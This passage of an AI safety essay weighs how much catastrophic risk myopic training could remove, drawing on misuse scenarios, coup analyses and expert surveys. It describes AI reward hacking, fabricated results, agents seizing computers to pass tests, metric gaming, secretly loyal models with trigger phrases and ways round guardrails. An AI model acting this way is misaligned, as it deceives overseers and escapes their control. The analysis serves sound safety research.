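His method seems right, and it applies to myopia too. The comparison should be between a myopic model and the model the same developer would otherwise have released. The extortionist would have got his list of weak points from either, so the list doesn't count against myopia.

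### Which side a myopic design falls on

Setting γ to 0 limits an AI's aims without making it adopt the user's aims. A model trained only this way has no particular tendency to obey anyone, so this part of the design seems to avoid the dilemma.

Non-myopic approval uses the overseer's judgement to reward every action, which makes it a method of getting an AI to do what the people in charge want. Some suggested sources of this approval, such as AI judges with written principles, closely resemble the techniques that worry Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. MONA's non-myopic approval could therefore make misuse easier, while its myopic optimization should leave misuse risk unchanged.

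Myopic training could raise misuse risk by preventing reward hacking in agents that criminals train. Suppose a gang trains an agent to steal passwords and rewards it for each one it reports. With ordinary training, the agent might learn to set up fake accounts at one step and "steal" their passwords at a later one. MONA would remove this incentive if the gang's overseer saw no value in setting up the accounts, and the gang would get an agent that stole real passwords. The GTG-1002 operators had a similar problem when Claude invented results, although nobody has shown that reward hacking was the cause.

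A myopic AI might also reassure a person who would otherwise be afraid to use it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, observes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned systems. If the AI hid its misalignment, the coup might succeed until the AI took power from its leaders. A truly myopic AI would not take power from them, so they would be safer and might stay in charge.

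The importance of these effects depends on who trains the model. A user who only prompts a finished model gets the dependability its developer has already built in, and developers work hard on that with or without myopia. The extra dependability from MONA mainly helps malicious overseers, who are fewer than malicious users but potentially much more powerful.

### Losing an AI that might resist

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe another way a less agentic AI could be easier to misuse. An AGI that coherently pursued fixed goals over long periods, including the goal of resisting misuse, should usually succeed in resisting it because of its superhuman abilities. An AGI with little agency would have no such intention, which would remove one obstacle to misuse. They suggest that lower agency may reduce misalignment risk while raising misuse risk.

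Myopia seems to weaken an AI's resistance to misuse, since a myopic system can refuse only for reasons that its training has attached to the present step. But far-sighted systems may not resist much either. Developers might instil resistance only partially, and customers don't want an assistant that refuses to do as they ask. Many safety researchers also want AI to be *corrigible*, which means that people can correct its goals, but this also lets people redirect it to bad ones.

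Myopia therefore gives up a defence that few developers are trying to build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think agency makes misuse more severe in systems less capable than AGI, because an agent can pursue a dangerous objective by itself once someone has given it one. A short horizon may help limit misuse of these systems.

### Wider release

Developers who believe a design is safe may release it to more people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a version of this danger, in which an alignment technique that works but isn't reliable enough gives a false impression of safety and the resulting lack of caution helps people misuse the system.

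Suppose myopia makes each malicious user 20 percent less likely to cause a disaster, and the developer responds by doubling the number of people with access. If the proportion of malicious users stays the same, the expected number of disasters rises by 60 percent (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). A 25 percent increase in access would be enough to cancel the benefit. If myopia gives no protection against misuse, any increase in access makes misuse more likely.

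Releasing the weights would be the riskiest form of wider access, since fine-tuning can undo the myopia. A developer who released them because the model was myopic would be relying on a safeguard that any competent recipient could remove.

Restricting access to AI has its own risks. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats catastrophic misuse as a danger but warns against reserving advanced AI for a privileged few, and favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that publicly available models help independent safety researchers, and that concentrating powerful AI in a few hands makes catastrophic misuse by those who hold it more likely. Wider release therefore increases the danger from the many people who might build a weapon or attack a hospital, but it may reduce the danger from a government or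 company with a monopoly.

There is no clear case of a developer releasing a model more widely because it was myopic, so the idea that companies would do this is still a guess. It's a reasonable one, since companies earn money from access and already cite safety testing when they launch models.

### Less help with long plans

If myopic training makes an AI worse at long projects, it also makes it worse at long criminal ones. At the pace of the GTG-1002 examples, one operator could in principle have kept 20 to 30 copies of Claude busy. If a myopic agent needed a minute of attention every 10 minutes, the same person could manage only about ten, and the group would need two or three times as many operators for the same work. A state-sponsored group could probably hire them, but a lone extortionist might have to attack fewer hospitals.

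Any reduction in misuse risk from myopia is hard to keep. As non-myopic approval makes up for more of the agent's lack of foresight, the agent becomes more useful to criminals. A criminal can also use a short program to keep the agent running. Even if neither method worked well, the criminal could switch to another developer's far-sighted model, so one company's restraint would reduce misuse only to the extent that its model was better than the alternatives.

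The MONA experiments provide little evidence of how much myopia hinders criminals, because the ordinary agents' extra reward came from cheating. Testing this would require comparing myopic and ordinary agents on long projects that need real planning.

### Misuse that needs an AI with a lasting aim

Some misuse might be impossible without an AI that pursues a person's goal as its own for months or years. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if the AI dropped the goal after every task and someone had to assign the next one.

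*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, outlines 13 disasters that people could bring about with very powerful AI. Martin counts any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions as misuse, including careless decisions that weren't meant to cause harm. He groups the scenarios into war, totalitarianism and "decay", in which society gradually becomes more fragile. He worries most about war, which he rates high in severity and moderate in plausibility. He considers totalitarianism fairly implausible and most forms of decay less severe. These ratings are initial judgements that he says don't rest on rigorous evidence.

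Nearly all of these scenarios could happen without a far-sighted AI. In one, the United States and China fight a brief war with drone swarms, new bioweapons and advanced nuclear weapons. The governments want to win the war, and the AI only has to design and operate the weapons. In another, AI makes cyberattacks, bioweapons and autonomous weapons so cheap that terrorist groups can use them almost continuously. Martin considers bioweapons and cyberattacks the most urgent dangers, partly because they depend so much on software and spread easily.

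In the misuse scenario that comes closest to needing an AI with a lasting aim, a company secretly develops an aligned superintelligent AI. Fearing that a rival will do the same, it uses the AI to dominate the economy, manipulate the public and neutralise the world's armed forces, and then sets up an authoritarian world government. A far-sighted AI could carry out this plan almost alone. With a myopic AI, the executives would have to direct each stage themselves or build a system that did, which would be slower and would probably mean more people knew the secret.

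Martin also explains that misuse becomes the main concern only if AI develops gradually enough for people to remain in charge of it, and if the systems are reasonably well aligned, lack autonomy, or at least appear aligned. Myopia, if it worked, would help satisfy those conditions, so his scenarios give a fair picture of the dangers that would remain.

### Seizing power with loyal AI

Coups are a separate case because they rely on loyalty, which sounds like a lasting aim. Forethought notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could replace them and remove that check. All the routes to a coup that Forethought describes require AI far more capable than today's.

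In the simplest case, a leader replaces people with AI that obeys him alone. Forethought imagines a country that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, some of the robots may obey. Myopia wouldn't prevent this, because a soldier that cares only about carrying out the current order is as useful to the leader as one devoted to him.

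*Secret loyalty*, in which an AI appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing one person's interests, depends much more on a lasting aim. The head of an AI company might order its AI staff to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into their successors, until a secretly loyal system controlled military robots. This resembles scheming, except that the hidden goal belongs to a person. A truly myopic AI has no reason to hide an agenda and wait.

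There are two ways around this protection. First, developers could train a myopic model to behave lawfully until it receives a secret phrase, and then to obey whoever sent the phrase. The model wouldn't need to plan for that moment or care about it beforehand. Second, the head of the company, who is best placed to create a secret loyalty, also has the most influence over whether the company uses myopic training at all.

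A small group might also gain exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, hacking or political strategy. The group could ask it for one plan or weapon at a time. A far-sighted AI would save the group work, but the group already has the motive and persistence.

Forethought adds that coup leaders might use AI to preserve their rule and pursue their goals indefinitely. Myopia could matter more here, because a ruler can't assign new tasks after he dies. Myopic systems would keep pursuing his goals only if his successors, or software he had left behind, kept giving them instructions.

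| Scenario | Who keeps the plan going | Does it need an AI with a lasting aim? |
|---|---|---|
| War with AI-designed weapons | Governments and armed forces | No |
| Terrorism with cheap AI-made weapons | The terrorist groups | No |
| A company takes over the world with an aligned superintelligence | The executives, the AI or both | Not strictly, but it would make the plan much easier |
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI | The leader | No |
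| AI hides its loyalty to one person across several generations | Mostly the AI | Yes, unless a secret trigger takes its place |
| A small group has sole access to superhuman AI | The group | No |
| AI continues a ruler's programme after his death | The AI | Yes, unless a successor or program gives the instructions |

Forethought's proposed defences would be useful whether or not the AI is myopic. They mostly concern who can command and inspect the AI, and include training AI to refuse to insert secret loyalties, auditing models along with their training data and code, and giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup.

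### Scientist AI

Limiting an AI's planning horizon leaves most misuse possible, and removing its goals altogether might seem to prevent more. Scientist AI, the question-answering system that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is designed to have no goals. They mention a short planning horizon as one way to stop an agent from forming complex and dangerous plans, but Scientist AI isn't meant to be an agent. One component writes causal theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory of earlier questions.

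A myopic agent still prefers some outcomes to others within its step, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to have no preferences about the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to escape human control, and that removing any one of these would prevent most dangers of losing control. Their design removes the goals and greatly restricts the ability to act. But a malicious user already has goals and can act for himself, and he wants the AI for its intelligence, which Scientist AI is designed to keep.

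Bengio and colleagues write that their Scientist AI design is meant to prevent accidental loss of control and that preventing misuse needs further measures. A user could ask Scientist AI to help design a bioweapon or write propaganda aimed at particular voters. The user could also turn it into an agent by asking for one step after another, as with a myopic chatbot.

Scientist AI's main technical safeguard is a second copy of the system that acts as a *guardrail*. It estimates the probability that answering a question would cause harm, and blocks the answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold. It is meant to consider every plausible theory, not just the most likely one. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one predicts a 30 percent chance of serious harm while the other predicts none. The guardrail would put the chance at 15 percent, so a threshold of 5 percent would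 block the answer.

A guardrail of this kind could catch distant harms that myopic refusal misses, because it can predict them without having a goal that extends that far. It might catch a danger that the developers never thought to penalise in training. But like a trained refusal, it can't tell the hospital administrator from the extortionist if they ask the same question, and it can miss a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking parts.

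The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and someone who controls the whole system can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures alone can't solve these problems, and they also call for legislation, regulation and international treaties. Scientist AI is still a research plan, so there are no results on how well the guardrail would work.

### The channels compared

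The evidence for most of these effects is thin, and no one appears to have directly measured how a model's horizon changes the harm people do with it.

| Channel | Effect on misuse risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI still helps with single tasks such as finding security flaws | None | Fairly strong: in the GTG-1002 campaign, people linked small tasks into a long attack |
| Approval makes an agent more dependable for whoever trains it | Raises it, mainly through malicious overseers | Moderate for alignment techniques in general, untested for MONA |
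| People no longer fear that the AI will turn on them | Raises it | Weak: a plausible argument about would-be coup leaders |
| The AI has no long-term goal of resisting misuse | Raises it slightly | Weak: few developers are trying to build such resistance |
| Developers release a design that they think is safe more widely | Raises it for small groups, may lower it for monopolists | Weak: no clear case so far |
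| The AI is worse at long plans | Lowers it, especially for attackers with few staff | Weak: the experiments didn't measure this loss, and approval is meant to reduce it |
| The AI can't secretly hold a person's goal for years | Lowers it for some coups | Weak: follows from the definition of myopia, but a trigger or different training could get round it |

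## How much estimated catastrophic risk comes from the AI's own motives

Myopia can remove only the risk that depends on an AI having aims that extend beyond its current episode. Nobody seems to have asked experts directly what share of catastrophic risk this is, but several groups have asked them which AI catastrophes are most likely. The answers are hard to combine because they cover different kinds of catastrophe over different periods.

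### Dividing up an imagined catastrophe

In August 2020 three researchers surveyed people at leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers. They contacted 135 people and received 75 replies. Each respondent imagined that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, roughly one that ends humanity or permanently destroys its long-term potential. They then estimated how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

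- **Hostile superintelligence:** A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI:** Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
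- **War:** People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI.
- **Misuse:** People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. The researchers also added up each person's estimates for the three scenarios that involve misaligned AI. The median total was 50 percent, which is more than the sum of the three medians. This can happen because someone who puts most of their probability on one misalignment scenario has a high total but barely affects any scenario's median.

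This survey comes closest to dividing existential risk between AI's motives and people's, but the 50 percent figure doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while almost two-thirds gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 percent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the confidence they would have in the odds of a fair die.

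The mean estimates were higher than the medians, between 15 and 25 percent for each scenario. The means for war and misuse therefore add up to at least 30 percent, so even this group attributed a large part of the risk to people's own intentions. Some of the organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, exist largely because of worries about misaligned AI, which may have raised the misalignment total.

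The survey is also more than six years old. The respondents answered before anyone had seen AI agents break into real companies, whether for a hacking group or on their own initiative. In 2020, 69 percent of respondents said they had already lowered their estimate for hostile superintelligence since entering the field. They may not have found that scenario any less plausible, because taking other scenarios more seriously also lowers its share of the total.

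### Expert ratings for 2025 to 2030

The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers a much shorter period and uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can change their answers in later rounds.

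The experts considered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective ones.

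| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm with no new measures | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The researchers note in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the risk categories overlap and should not be combined into a single figure. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody took new measures, so adding the estimates would give a total of at least 180 percent.

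Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities as abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or simple failure. The 21.5 percent therefore includes some risk that depends on the AI's motives and some that doesn't. Nobody asked the experts to separate the two, so dividing one figure by another does not give the share that comes from the AI's motives either.

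The misalignment category is also broad. It includes reward hacking, and the experts' written comments describe very different events. One expert cited a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database during a legitimate task, and asked what would happen if an agent did the same to an aviation authority's passenger records. The same expert imagined a laboratory AI creating a dangerous virus while trying to solve a problem for people. An AI could cause any of these harms without caring about anything beyond its task.

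Another expert expected many narrow systems, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, and thought them more likely within five years than a single superintelligence. A third worried that misaligned agents would run long cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, perhaps after developers had failed to notice the misalignment. A hidden long-term aim fits this scenario much better than the one with narrow systems. The 17 percent estimate therefore overstates the risk from AI with lasting aims, by an unknown amount.

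A different group of experts rated each risk, which makes comparisons harder. In the survey, 125 people claimed expertise in misalignment and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Estimates are also uncertain within each group. The 95 percent interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, so the gap of about four percentage points between that risk and misalignment means little.

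One question avoided this problem, because all the experts chose from the full list up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5 percent. The next three were large-scale disinformation and surveillance, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Misalignment was not in the top five, and four of the five risks mainly involve what people do with AI or how society changes because of it.

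The experts expected cost-effective measures to cut the misalignment risk by nearly half and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by slightly less, so the relative size of the two risks barely changes. These estimates are also hard to interpret, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague and experts may have imagined different ones.

The absolute figures are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. These biases matter less for the share of risk attributed to the AI's own motives, because a bias that raised every estimate by the same proportion would leave that share unchanged.

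### Forecasts to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from the survey held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Here a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today, dies within five years.

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
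|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' median estimates for AI-related catastrophes. The institute did not divide them by motive, so they could include both a war fought with AI-designed weapons and a takeover by a hostile AI.

The median expert also attributed about 67 percent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 percent if it is slow. These figures compare AI with other sources of catastrophe, so they don't measure how much of the risk comes from the AI's own motives. Some forecasters gave AI a high share because they expected it to be involved in almost every route to catastrophe, which could include a nuclear war that people started for their own reasons.

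The panel's forecasts for smaller disasters provide more information about causes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

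Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The institute did not name an AI pursuing its own long-term goal among the leading causes. A cyberattack could involve such an AI, but the Hugging Face breach shows that AI agents can carry out a serious attack just to pass a test.

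This ranking suggests that the AI's own motives account for a small share of the risk of disasters at this scale. It also puts deliberate weaponisation below infrastructure errors, so much of the remaining risk may come from mistakes rather than malicious use.

The panel also forecast harms that depend mainly on people. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. Many forecasters expected criminals to use AI for deception, such as fake recordings and personalised messages. The median expert also saw a roughly 25 percent chance that rapid progress would leave two of today's eight largest democracies authoritarian by 2040.

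### Epidemics that people cause

The clearest estimates of a risk that doesn't depend on an AI's motives concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters, who estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 3 percent at the lower rate and about 14 percent at the higher one, if the rates held constant.

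All of the fivefold increase comes from what people might do with the models. They could cause an epidemic by accident or on purpose, and the AI wouldn't need an aim of its own in either case. However, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than the institute's catastrophe of 2026 and nowhere near existential. The forecast shows that AI could greatly increase one kind of risk without having any motive, but it doesn't show how large that risk is compared with the risk of an AI takeover.

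The institute later told forecasters the results of the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices with only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also thought this risk would only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts, which is a reason to treat the experts' 1.5 percent with some caution.

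### What safety leaders want more work on

The most recent survey of people who work on existential risk was in February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, questioned attendees before the event. Of those attendees, 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14 to 50 percent.

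The 25 percent is not an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, because the question did not specify a cause and respondents understood disempowerment differently. One thought it much more likely than extinction but not necessarily bad. Another thought extinction would be hard to bring about and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

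The organisers also asked where the field should spend more or less effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by people, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

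Critics objected that the organisers invited people who broadly agreed with one another and then gave them reading that promoted work on AI-enabled takeover. One critic guessed that the invitees' views represented about 30 percent of thinking in the field. An organiser agreed that the reading could have influenced some answers, but said that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

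Even with perfect sampling, the scores would not show which risk people think is larger, because the question was about additional effort. Someone could think that misaligned AI is the greatest danger but already gets most of the attention. A critic also pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which case more work on one risk means less on another. The scores do suggest that people in this part of the field now take human-led takeover very seriously, but they don't show how much their estimates have changed since 2020.

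### Which scenarios need an AI with lasting aims

The motive share counts only catastrophes that would not have happened if the AI systems had given no weight to anything after their current episode. This criterion is narrower than the survey categories, which separate misalignment from misuse.

| Scenario | Estimate | Does it need an AI with lasting aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile superintelligence | 10–12.5% of existential AI risk (2020) | Yes |
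| Influence-seeking AI | 10–12.5% (2020) | Usually |
| Easy-to-measure goals | 10–12.5% (2020) | Often not |
| War worsened by AI | 10–12.5% (2020) | No |
| Deliberate misuse | 10–12.5% (2020) | Rarely, as in some coups |
| Other existential scenarios | 20% (2020) | Unknown |
| Misalignment | About 17% by 2030 | Sometimes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% by 2030 | Sometimes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% by 2030 | No |
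| Centralisation of power | 18.0% by 2030 | Rarely |
| Errors in critical infrastructure | Among the likeliest causes of a smaller disaster | No |
| Epidemic that people cause | 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with more capable AI | No |

The scenario about easy-to-measure goals makes the most difference. Suppose a government uses an AI to run its benefits offices and scores it each month on how few complaints come in. The AI makes the complaint form longer and harder to find, so complaints fall and officials think the service is improving. If many institutions work this way for decades, the public may lose the ability to find out what is going wrong or to change it.

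This is misalignment, because the government wanted a better service and the AI pursued something else. But the AI needs to care only about this month's complaints to act this way, so a myopic AI would do the same unless its overseer noticed the longer form and disapproved of it. The AI's lasting aims would matter only in some versions of the case, for example if it worked to stop officials from changing the measure, since a new measure would affect only its later scores.

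Most versions of the influence-seeking AI scenario probably require lasting aims, because an AI that permanently takes influence away from humanity would normally have to hold on to it far beyond any one task. But an AI could also seek influence because it helps within a single long episode, as the Hugging Face agents sought control of other computers to pass their tests.

Myopic designs leave in place most of the risk from scenarios driven by people, except for plans that rely on the AI to keep pursuing a person's goal, such as a secret loyalty passed from one generation of AI to the next.

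### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Richard Ngo has argued against dividing AI risk into misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, he observes that people now use AI as a tool, but that misusing an AI agent will mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that instruction, the agent may behave just like a misaligned agent that chose the same goal, so Ngo doubts that the instruction should determine how people classify the threat.

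He points out that the technical work overlaps too. Developers need to monitor both what AI systems do and what users ask of them, and they can use many of the same tools for both. An AI waiting for a chance to pursue its own plan resembles one that somebody has secretly trained to misbehave when it receives a certain input, because in both cases developers have to find an unknown situation in which the behaviour changes sharply. Hidden messages between two AI systems resemble a user's attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, because in each case an input leads a model to do something bad.

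Ngo also thinks that the categories are unhelpful for policy because each contains very different threats. People often discuss the risk that terrorists might use publicly available AI to make bioweapons, which is an argument for restricting access. But armed forces have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have powerful AI even if public access is restricted. If armed forces are the main concern, public access might help other people defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single remote server is a very different problem from one that an army uses everywhere.

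Ngo proposes the term *misaligned coalition* for a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Such coalitions could range from terrorist groups to large organisations. The AI systems or the people might be in charge, or nobody might know which. Ngo thinks most technical and policy work can go ahead without finding out.

Some of this is clearly right. A company under attack has to close the same security holes whether a hacking group or an AI chose it as a target, and it may never learn which. His point about different actors also applies to the surveys. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their category for weapons and cyberattacks covers both national weapons programmes and lone individuals, so governments can learn little from the 21.0 percent about whom to restrict.

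But some safeguards work only on the first step. Two coalitions could look the same from outside, though in one a gang directs a group of AI agents and in the other an AI with a long-term plan directs a gang. If the AI systems in both became myopic, the first gang could carry on, but the second coalition would lose its planner. Checking customers' identities might have the opposite result, since it could stop the first gang from getting access to the AI but would do nothing about an AI that a company runs on its own computers.

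*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) keeps this information without relying on two broad categories. It classifies risks separately by whether anyone intends the harm and by whether the risk comes from people, AI or both. Its measures against intentional harm include identity checks, and its measures for risks that come from AI include building AI that doesn't act as an agent. It classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional and human, and its combined category could include Ngo's coalitions.

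Ngo's argument more seriously undermines the idea that the risk divides into an AI's part and a human part. Suppose a general wants to stage a coup, and an AI adviser with its own long-term plan encourages him and helps him succeed. If the coup needed both the general's ambition and the AI's plan to succeed, it counts fully toward both the share of risk that depends on the AI's motives and the share that depends on a malicious person. The two shares can therefore add up to more than 100 percent, so even if the AI's motives accounted for 40 percent of the risk, malicious people and errors could account for more than 60 percent.

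### A range for the motive share

The 50 percent from 2020 is the only figure that can serve as a starting point, and it is closer to a ceiling than an estimate. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios were almost the same, so it is reasonable to assume that each contributes about 17 percentage points. Without the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, about 33 points remain. If a third of those are removed to account for AI systems that seek power only within one episode, or for changes in opinion since 2020, the share falls to about 22 percent.

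The share could be higher mainly because of the "other" category. Most of the scenarios that respondents described there had no public write-up, so it's unclear how many involve an AI with lasting aims. If they all did, adding the category's median of 20 percent would bring the total to about 53 percent. This is a crude estimate because medians don't strictly add up, but it suggests a range of roughly 20 to 50 percent for existential catastrophes, with about a third as a reasonable middle guess.

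The range is this wide partly because nobody has asked people to estimate how much risk would remain if every AI cared only about its current task. A survey that asked this would settle which scenarios count as coming from the AI's motives, but respondents would still disagree about which scenarios are likely. For example, someone who attributes 70 percent of the risk to hostile superintelligence already puts the motive share above the range, while someone who attributes 90 percent to misuse puts it below.

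The share of risk that comes from the AI's own motives also depends on the size of the catastrophe. A cyberattack or a power grid fault could cause $100 billion of damage without any AI planning it, and the panel's ranking of likely causes suggests that AI motives account for less than 20 percent of such disasters. Permanently disempowering humanity is much harder because survivors would try to recover, and an AI that worked against them for years is one of the more plausible ways to prevent recovery. People could also prevent it, for instance through a lasting dictatorship, so the share need not be close to 100 percent even at this scale.

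The motive share also depends on the period considered. Over the next five years, people will probably remain better than AI at sustaining a large plan, which raises the share of risk from misuse and mistakes. By 2100 that may no longer be true. Episodes may also become longer as developers train AI on projects that last for months, and an AI could then, within a single episode, cause much of the harm people fear from AI with lasting aims. The definition used here would exclude such a catastrophe from the motive share, even though the AI had chosen the harmful goal itself.

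## How much total risk myopia could remove

Myopia can prevent a catastrophe only if the catastrophe depends on an AI's lasting aims, the developer made that AI myopic, and the myopia works. A simple formula multiplies the three conditions:

fraction of total risk removed = motive share × prevention × adoption

*Prevention* is the fraction of catastrophes within the motive share that myopia would stop in systems designed to be myopic. *Adoption* is the fraction of dangerous systems that developers design that way.

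| Motive share | Prevention | Adoption | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 5% |

These inputs are illustrative. The motive shares fall within the rough range of 20 to 50 percent that surveys suggest for existential catastrophes, but nobody has measured the prevention or adoption rates. A prevention rate of 80 percent is generous because it assumes myopic training usually produces a system with short-term aims.

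Halving any input halves the result, so the input that matters most is the one that could plausibly change most. If only one input in the second row changed, perfect prevention would raise the result from 10 to 12.5 percent, a motive share of 1 would raise it to 20 percent, and universal adoption would raise it to 40 percent. Adoption is probably close to zero now, since no large AI company appears to train its main models to be myopic. Even perfect myopia in every system would remove only the motive share of the risk, or a quarter if that share is 0.25.

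The formula gives a fraction of the total risk, so it doesn't require an estimate of the total. This helps because there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. But people mean different things by "doom", and the motive share may be very different for literal extinction than for a collapse of civilisation.

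### Multiplying rough guesses

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) also estimates AI risk by multiplying uncertain probabilities. It lists four things that could save humanity. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI did arrive, its goals might lead it to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure.

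Someone who gives each safeguard a 90 percent chance of working puts the chance that all four fail at 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who gives each a 10 percent chance of working puts it at 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A ninefold difference in the estimate for each safeguard therefore produces a more than 6,000-fold difference in the result.

The myopia formula has the same weakness, even though it has fewer inputs. A motive share of 0.2, prevention of 0.5 and adoption of 0.05 give 0.5 percent. A motive share of 0.5, prevention of 0.9 and universal adoption give 45 percent, which is 90 times as much, mostly because adoption is higher.

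Cappelen and colleagues also condition each probability on the failure of the earlier safeguards. The myopia formula needs similar care, because the developers who adopt myopia may be the cautious ones, whose systems would have been less dangerous even without it. If the quarter of systems that are myopic would otherwise have carried only a tenth of the total risk, the figure in the second row of the table falls from 10 percent to 4 percent.

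The formula also assumes that each system adds its own separate share of risk. Suppose four companies use the same training method, and it gives dangerous long-term aims either to all their models or to none. If one company switches to myopic training, the other three still produce dangerous models whenever the method is bad, so the chance of catastrophe may hardly change. Making a quarter of systems myopic would then remove far less than 10 percent of the risk. Myopic systems might help people catch the others, but the formula does not include that benefit.

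### Two corrections

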